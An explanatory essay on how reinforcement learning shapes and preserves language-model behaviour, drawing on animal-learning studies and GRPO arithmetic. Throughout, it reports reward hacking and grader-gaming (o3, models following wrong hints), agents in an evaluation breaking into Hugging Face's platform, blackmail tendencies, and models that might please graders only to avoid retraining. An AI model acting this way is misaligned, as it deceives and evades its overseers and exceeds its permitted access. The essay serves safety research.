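These experiments changed the training text, not the number of values a reward could take. They also concern behaviour that may not have come from rewards. *How Anthropic aligns its models* reports that Anthropic traced the blackmail to the pretrained model. The later training was mostly ordinary chat, which didn't cover situations where the model acts on its own with tools, so the tendency remained.

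Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was less optimistic in a December 2026 update on its priorities. In it, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who had to try several kinds of training before finding some that generalized, and the most natural kind didn't.

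### Do models come to want reward?

A language model doesn't start out seeking reward, and the researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training need not make it do so. On this view, a reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action, and the model needn't represent the reward at all. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of an agent that gets a reward for picking up trash. Training could build a pattern such as "if there is trash in front of me, grab it", and an agent with that pattern would collect plenty of reward without representing reward.

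Several results support this account of training. In the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, one sentence in the prompt changed what the model learned from nearly identical rewards. This makes sense if training strengthened the thinking that led to each hack, but it is hard to explain if the model was simply learning to want the reward. Different versions of OLMo-2 also learned different things from the same random rewards.

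*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and tracked the same features throughout training. The changes were small and gradual, mostly in features related to formatting. Artificially strengthening those features recovered about 80% of the improvement from training. If training mostly brings out what is already in the model, it seems less likely to create a new desire from nothing. But a small change could still make an existing habit of thinking about graders much more common.

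This seems to be roughly what happened to o3, and Turner's argument allows for it. If a model sometimes reasons "the grader will probably check this" and the reasoning leads to higher scores, training strengthens that computation like any other. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner for the point that a model can earn high rewards without representing reward, and they reserve the term "reward-seeking" for models that do represent it. Their results are evidence against inferring from Turner's argument that reward-seeking is too unnatural to worry about, while the null result on Olmo 3 is evidence that enough reward doesn't always produce it.

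Meinke believes that leading models are now fairly consistently reward-seeking, and cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's platform. Training had surely never rewarded that particular act, so Meinke concludes that the agents worked it out from a general pursuit of high scores. METR, an independent evaluator, found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, which fits Meinke's conclusion. A supporter of Turner could answer that training had rewarded many smaller acts of getting around obstacles and looking for grading code, and that the agents were repeating a habit on a larger scale.

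Watching what models do while someone is grading them may not be enough to identify their motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being retrained. Both would keep pleasing the grader while it had power over them, but the second would have no reason to continue afterward.

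## What makes trained behaviour last in a language model?

A dog that learned to sit in a weekly class may ignore the same command at home. Animal trainers guard against this by starting while the animal is young, practising in many settings, weaning it off rewards, and still giving an occasional reward long after the lessons end. Each practice suggests something to try with language models.

A developer could start rewarding good behaviour during pre-training, as soon as a model does anything recognizably good or bad. Newly weaned rats learn arbitrary discriminations faster and more reliably than adults, possibly because a mammal's brain changes most easily while the animal depends on its parents. A language model has no comparable period, because its developer chooses how much each stage of training can change it. Early training might still help if later learning builds on it, but training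 on trillions of words of later text could also erase its effects.

Varying the setting would mean training the model on many kinds of prompt, including some with misleading cues, so that it doesn't tie the behaviour to an incidental feature of the training data. Weaning it off rewards would mean withholding them for some good answers.

Occasional rewards after training can't directly maintain a language model's behaviour, because a released model normally stops learning. It can adapt to a user within a conversation, but only because it reads the earlier messages. To reinforce a behaviour after release, a developer has to collect users' reactions and use them to train the next version.

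A language model's trained behaviour doesn't fade from disuse, so to test how durable it is, researchers can train the model further, put it in situations its training didn't cover, or write prompts that pressure it to behave differently.

### Why withdrawing the reward leaves a habit in place

Extinction fails even during training with GRPO, which compares attempts only with each other and so leaves a habit unchanged when every attempt earns 0. This may be specific to GRPO. PPO learns to predict the reward, so after a long run of passes it predicts a reward near 1. If the rewards then stopped, every attempt would get an advantage near −1 until the prediction fell. This resembles a rat's response when an expected reward doesn't arrive.

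On average, though, the negative advantage has no effect on the habit. Suppose a model follows the habit in 90% of its attempts and an alternative in the other 10%. In a simplified case with only these two options and a step size of 1, an advantage of −1 lowers the habit's log-odds by 0.1 after an attempt that followed it and raises them by 0.9 after an attempt that didn't. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the habit's probability divided by the alternative's.) Attempts with the habit are nine times as common, so the two effects cancel on average. A real run can still drift because it samples a limited number of attempts, but not in any consistent direction.

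A KL penalty pulls a model toward the reference model. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the penalty returns the share of wrong answers to its level in the reference model. The penalty therefore removes a habit only if the reference lacks it, and preserves the habit if the reference is a copy that already has it.

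He, Jiang and colleagues report something similar to failed extinction in *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*. They trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, then tried to remove the habit. Among the questions a model gets right without the hint, their "exploit rate" is the share on which it switches to the hinted answer when the hint appears.

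In Qwen3-4B, the exploit rate was 72% before GRPO and 79% after it. He and colleagues attribute this to too few normal answers among the model's attempts, which left GRPO little to compare. When they first gave the model a short round of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, GRPO reduced the exploit rate to 1%. The run without fine-tuning also halved the model's accuracy on questions without hints, from 47% to 24%, so training did change the model and this isn't a pure case of zero advantage.

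### Rewarding only some of the correct answers

A developer who wants to imitate a partial schedule has to withhold rewards at random from individual correct attempts. Switching off the reward for half of the prompts wouldn't work, because every attempt at those prompts would earn 0 and GRPO would learn nothing from them.

Suppose each correct attempt has a 50% chance of earning its 1, and wrong attempts always earn 0. Correct attempts then average 0.5 instead of 1, so the gap between right and wrong halves but still points the same way. In the running example, two of the eight programs pass all their tests, and GRPO would assign these advantages:

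| Correct programs that get their reward | Chance | Advantage of the two correct programs | Advantage of each failed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | +1.73 and +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One | 50% | +2.65 and −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Neither | 25% | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Average | | +1.00 | −0.33 |

Half the time, training pushes a correct program down as hard as the failures. On average, the correct programs lead the failures by 1.33, compared with 2.31 when both correct programs always get their reward. The lead falls by less than half because dividing by the spread of the rewards makes up for some of the loss.

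Rad and colleagues give a general rule for random errors in a binary reward. Let $J$ be the chance that a correct answer earns the reward minus the chance that a wrong answer does. In a large group, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong answers by

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Withholding half of the deserved rewards gives a $J$ of 0.5, and Rad and colleagues estimate that training then needs roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point.

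Their formula implies that the cost depends heavily on how good the model already is:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Gap with full rewards | Gap with half withheld | Speed compared with full rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 3.20 | 70% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.15 | 58% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.01 | 30% |
| 99% | 10.05 | 1.00 | 10% |

When a model is nearly always right and every correct answer is rewarded, GRPO penalises the rare wrong answer heavily. If half of the correct answers also earn 0, the wrong answer gets the same reward as they do, and the penalty is much weaker. Late in training, ten times as many steps would cut the remaining errors to about a hundredth if every correct answer were rewarded, but only to about a tenth if half were not. Phasing out rewards once a model performs well, as a dog trainer would, therefore withholds them when doing so slows learning most.

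Rad and colleagues tested the rule by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with deliberate errors in the reward. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training.

| Correct answers that earn the reward | Wrong answers that earn it | $J$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
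| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of $J$ had the predicted effect. With 70% of deserved rewards withheld, the model still made 40% of the full improvement. Withholding deserved rewards also did less harm than giving undeserved ones at the same $J$. The formula explains this too, because at 13% accuracy it gives a gap of 1.56 when deserved rewards are withheld and 0.68 when undeserved ones are given.

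The paper's slogan is that noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate. The experiment supports the claim about rate better than the claim about the final outcome, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps, before any had levelled off. The slogan also depends on the errors being random. When Rahman and colleagues used wrong reference answers, the same wrong answer earned the reward every time, so $J$ was negative for those problems. That fits the decline they saw in Llama, and in Qwen on graph puzzles, once half of the reference answers were wrong.

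### Is a language model more like a rat or a toad?

After rewards stop, rats that were rewarded only some of the time during training keep responding longer than rats that were rewarded every time, while toads show the opposite effect. Papini's group thinks that each reward strengthens a toad's response but leaves no record of how often rewards came. Policy gradient training works the same way, so a model trained with it should resemble the toads.

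Suppose that training with full rewards raises a habit's log-odds from 0 to 4, a probability of 98%. With half the rewards withheld, the same number of training steps might raise them only to 2, or 88%. If later training works against the habit and lowers the log-odds by 0.5 per round, the first habit is back at even odds after eight rounds and the second after four. If a developer trained the second model for longer, until the two habits were equally strong, they should last about equally long, whereas in rats a partially rewarded habit can outlast a stronger one.

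This is an inference from how the update works. A brief search found no experiments that varied the reward schedule in training and then measured how long a language model's behaviour lasted. The search did not cover tests comparing binary and graded rewards.

The prediction would change if the model could work out the reward schedule, which it can do only if it sees the rewards. In ordinary GRPO, the score changes the weights but never appears in the text the model reads. But an agent that submits code, reads the verdict and tries again does see something like a reward. If a faulty checker rejected three out of four correct submissions at random, training would favour agents that resubmit the same code after a rejection, because that often works. An agent trained with a reliable checker would learn to change its code instead. If both agents were later given a checker that rejected everything,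 the first would probably keep resubmitting for much longer, like a rat that has learned that food can follow failure.

So a model could show rat-like persistence in how it reacts to feedback within a task, while the habits in its weights still behave like a toad's. A model that thinks about its grader might also treat every answer as if it counted, because it believes that only some do and can't tell which. It would have no such reason in the unrewarded cases if it could identify them.

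### When a removed behaviour comes back

He et al. also tested what happens to a removed habit when training continues. They compared ordinary GRPO and supervised fine-tuning with a new method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). PEARL saves examples of the bad behaviour, cuts them off at random points, and has the model continue from there. GRPO then compares several continuations from the same point, so the model also practises recovering from a bad start. With ordinary GRPO, the model rarely gets that practice once it has stopped making bad starts.

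After removing the cheating, the researchers trained the models on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning that had nothing to do with hints:

| Model | Removal method | Exploit rate before the reasoning data | Exploit rate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| | GRPO | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| | PEARL | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised fine-tuning | 3.6% | 4.2% |
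| | GRPO | 79.1% | 4.9% |
| | PEARL | 1.4% | 3.8% |

In GPT-OSS-20B, the exploit rate roughly doubled regardless of which method had removed the habit, so PEARL's advantage comes mostly from its lower starting point. All these final rates are also well below those of the original models, which followed the hint 26% and 20% of the time before being trained to do so. The most surprising result is from Qwen3-4B, where ordinary reasoning data nearly eliminated a habit that reinforcement learning with GRPO had left unchanged, presumably because the data showed the model another way to answer.

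Retraining a corrected model on the bad behaviour itself is a harsher test of whether the correction lasts. He et al. made GPT-OSS-20B broadly misaligned by training it on insecure code, then corrected it with general safety data. The correction reduced misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.6% with supervised fine-tuning, to under 1% with GRPO and to about zero with PEARL. They then trained the corrected models on insecure code again. After 6,000 examples, the rate rose to 17.4% in the model corrected by supervised fine-tuning but stayed under 1% in the GRPO model. At 18,000 examples, the GRPO model's rate had reached 3.2%, while the PEARL model's stayed near zero. It was harder to stop the cheating habit from returning, and on Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning withstood larger amounts of cheating data better than PEARL did.

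These results are some of the best evidence that two models can behave almost equally well after training but differ greatly in how long that behaviour lasts. They provide little evidence about binary and graded rewards, because the methods differ in which answers the model is trained on.

A returning exploit resembles resurgence in one respect, since removal suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it. But retraining a model on insecure code teaches it the old behaviour again, whereas a resurgent animal gets no reward for returning to its old lever. The reasoning data is a closer match because it contains no cheating, though nobody withdrew a reward for honest answers there either. The exact equivalent would be to continue reinforcement learning while giving 0 to both honest and cheating answers. An animal or a child often returns to the old behaviour under those conditions, but GRPO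 would leave both behaviours unchanged. Behavioural momentum theory's advice to reward the replacement less often doesn't transfer either. This is supposed to add less mass to the old behaviour, but in a language model it would only weaken the replacement.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return to what they learned in pre-training. In one experiment, they trained a model on three sets of example answers in turn, saving a checkpoint after each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones, and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers produced a lower training loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the text) in all 27 comparisons. However, some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and answers from an earlier checkpoint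 might simply be easier to predict.

In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe or positive text, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on the most safe or positive text behaved best at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

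This result fits poorly with the comparison to toads, which keep up a trained behaviour longer after more rewards. It looks more like the result in rats, which quit sooner after more rewarded trials. It also seems to conflict with the paper's theory, in which a larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring and should be harder to disturb. But these were small models of their time, and they learned from example answers, not rewards, so the result may not apply to habits that reinforcement learning builds.

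### How much old behaviour new training erases

Later training can also destroy good behaviour by accident. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and tool use. GRPO used a binary reward and no KL penalty. As the models got better at the new task, those trained with GRPO kept almost all their performance on unrelated tests, while those trained on example answers lost a lot, especially after learning mathematics.

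The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

GRPO might cause less forgetting because it trains on the model's own answers, or because it also makes wrong answers less likely. To separate these explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a simpler algorithm that reinforces correct answers and ignores wrong ones. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used negative examples but took its answers from another source caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The difference therefore came from training on the model's own answers, which keeps the new model close to the old one. But a model can also stay close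 without training on its own answers. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to keep the model as close as possible to the original caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

This experiment comes closest to testing how the form of the reward affects durability, and it suggests that penalizing failures adds little. But both algorithms used binary rewards, so it can't show whether training with a graded reward would cause more forgetting.

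If forgetting depends on KL divergence from the starting model, a graded reward that separates equally good answers might make a model lose more of its old abilities than a binary reward would, for no benefit. In the earlier example with five possible answers, the starting model was correct half the time. Under a binary reward, the always-correct policy closest to the starting model keeps the three correct answers in their old proportions, and its divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If the first answer earns slightly more than the others, then without a KL penalty the best policy gives only that answer, which started at 10%, and its divergence is $\ln 10$, or 2.30. Nobody has tested this prediction directly, and stopping training early would reduce the divergence under either reward.

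### What the starting point decides

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradients with a binary reward find the policy closest to the starting model among those that always answer correctly. The proof treats training as a series of complete refits to the model's own correct answers, which preserves the relative probabilities of those answers. Ordinary gradient steps instead favour the correct answer that is already most common.

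Geodesic, an AI safety research group, uses a toy model to show how training can increase the lead of a behaviour that is already more common. In the model, each behaviour's score, or logit, grows by its probability times its advantage. Suppose a model solves a problem one way in 20% of attempts, another way in 10%, and fails in the rest. Both methods have an advantage of 0.7. With a step size of 1, the first method's logit grows by 0.14 and the second's by 0.07, so the first method goes from twice as likely as the second to about 2.15 times as likely. The ratio rises again at the next step. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same kind of feedback for GRPO and two related algorithms, and Rad and colleagues find that the most common correct approach eventually replaces the others. In their analysis, a penalty at each step for moving away from the current policy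 stops the ratio from growing.

This weakens the case that binary rewards preserve old behaviour. In the five-answer example, plain gradient steps would leave the model giving only the second answer, which started at 22%. The divergence would be 1.51, about halfway between the binary ideal and the graded result.

Training can also settle early on one behaviour when another would have worked equally well. Geodesic simulated many runs from the same starting point, where two equally good behaviours were equally common. The runs ended differently depending on which behaviour was sampled by chance in the first few steps. Larger batches and smaller updates reduced the differences.

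Another of Geodesic's toy models compares honest work with a hack. Honest attempts succeed on 80% of the tasks, and the hack always works. If the model starts with 9% honest attempts, 1% hacks and 90% failures, honest work initially gains share about seven times as fast as the hack, because the model tries it much more often. But once the failures have gone and 99% of attempts are honest, the average reward is 0.802. Honest work averages only 0.8, so the hack slowly takes over. A good starting point delays this, but whether the honest habit lasts depends on when training stops.

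Honest work here is rewarded only some of the time, which animal researchers call a partial schedule, while the hack is rewarded every time, on a continuous schedule. A partial schedule might make the honest habit more persistent in a rat, but it is purely a disadvantage for the model, because any behaviour that is rewarded more reliably will displace the honest one. Geodesic cautions that the toy models don't prove that large language models learn this way.

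### When the setting changes

A behaviour can also disappear from situations that training never touched. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first taught the model to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. The same questions appeared under both labels. The model learned to pick each character about half the time and got 40% of the answers right under either label.

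The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a binary reward on questions labelled A only. Accuracy on those questions rose to 63%, but it fell to zero when the same questions were labelled B, even though the researchers had not punished or even tested answers under label B during training. Training had made the model more likely to act as Alice because Alice scored better, and Alice refuses questions labelled B. The result also held for a 27-billion-parameter model. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model learned to act as Bob and refused every question labelled A.

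Because the researchers built the model to fail in this way, the experiment shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is. It does make the advice to vary the setting more precise, since variety helps when it covers the distinction the model is using. In a version with six labels, the model could learn to answer under the three labels it trained on and refuse under the other three.

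Regular retraining can also fail to make trained behaviour last. Barzdukas and colleagues labelled tasks by year and built a model that did well only on the years it had trained on. After training on tasks from 2025, it underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance for that year, but it still underperformed on 2027 tasks.
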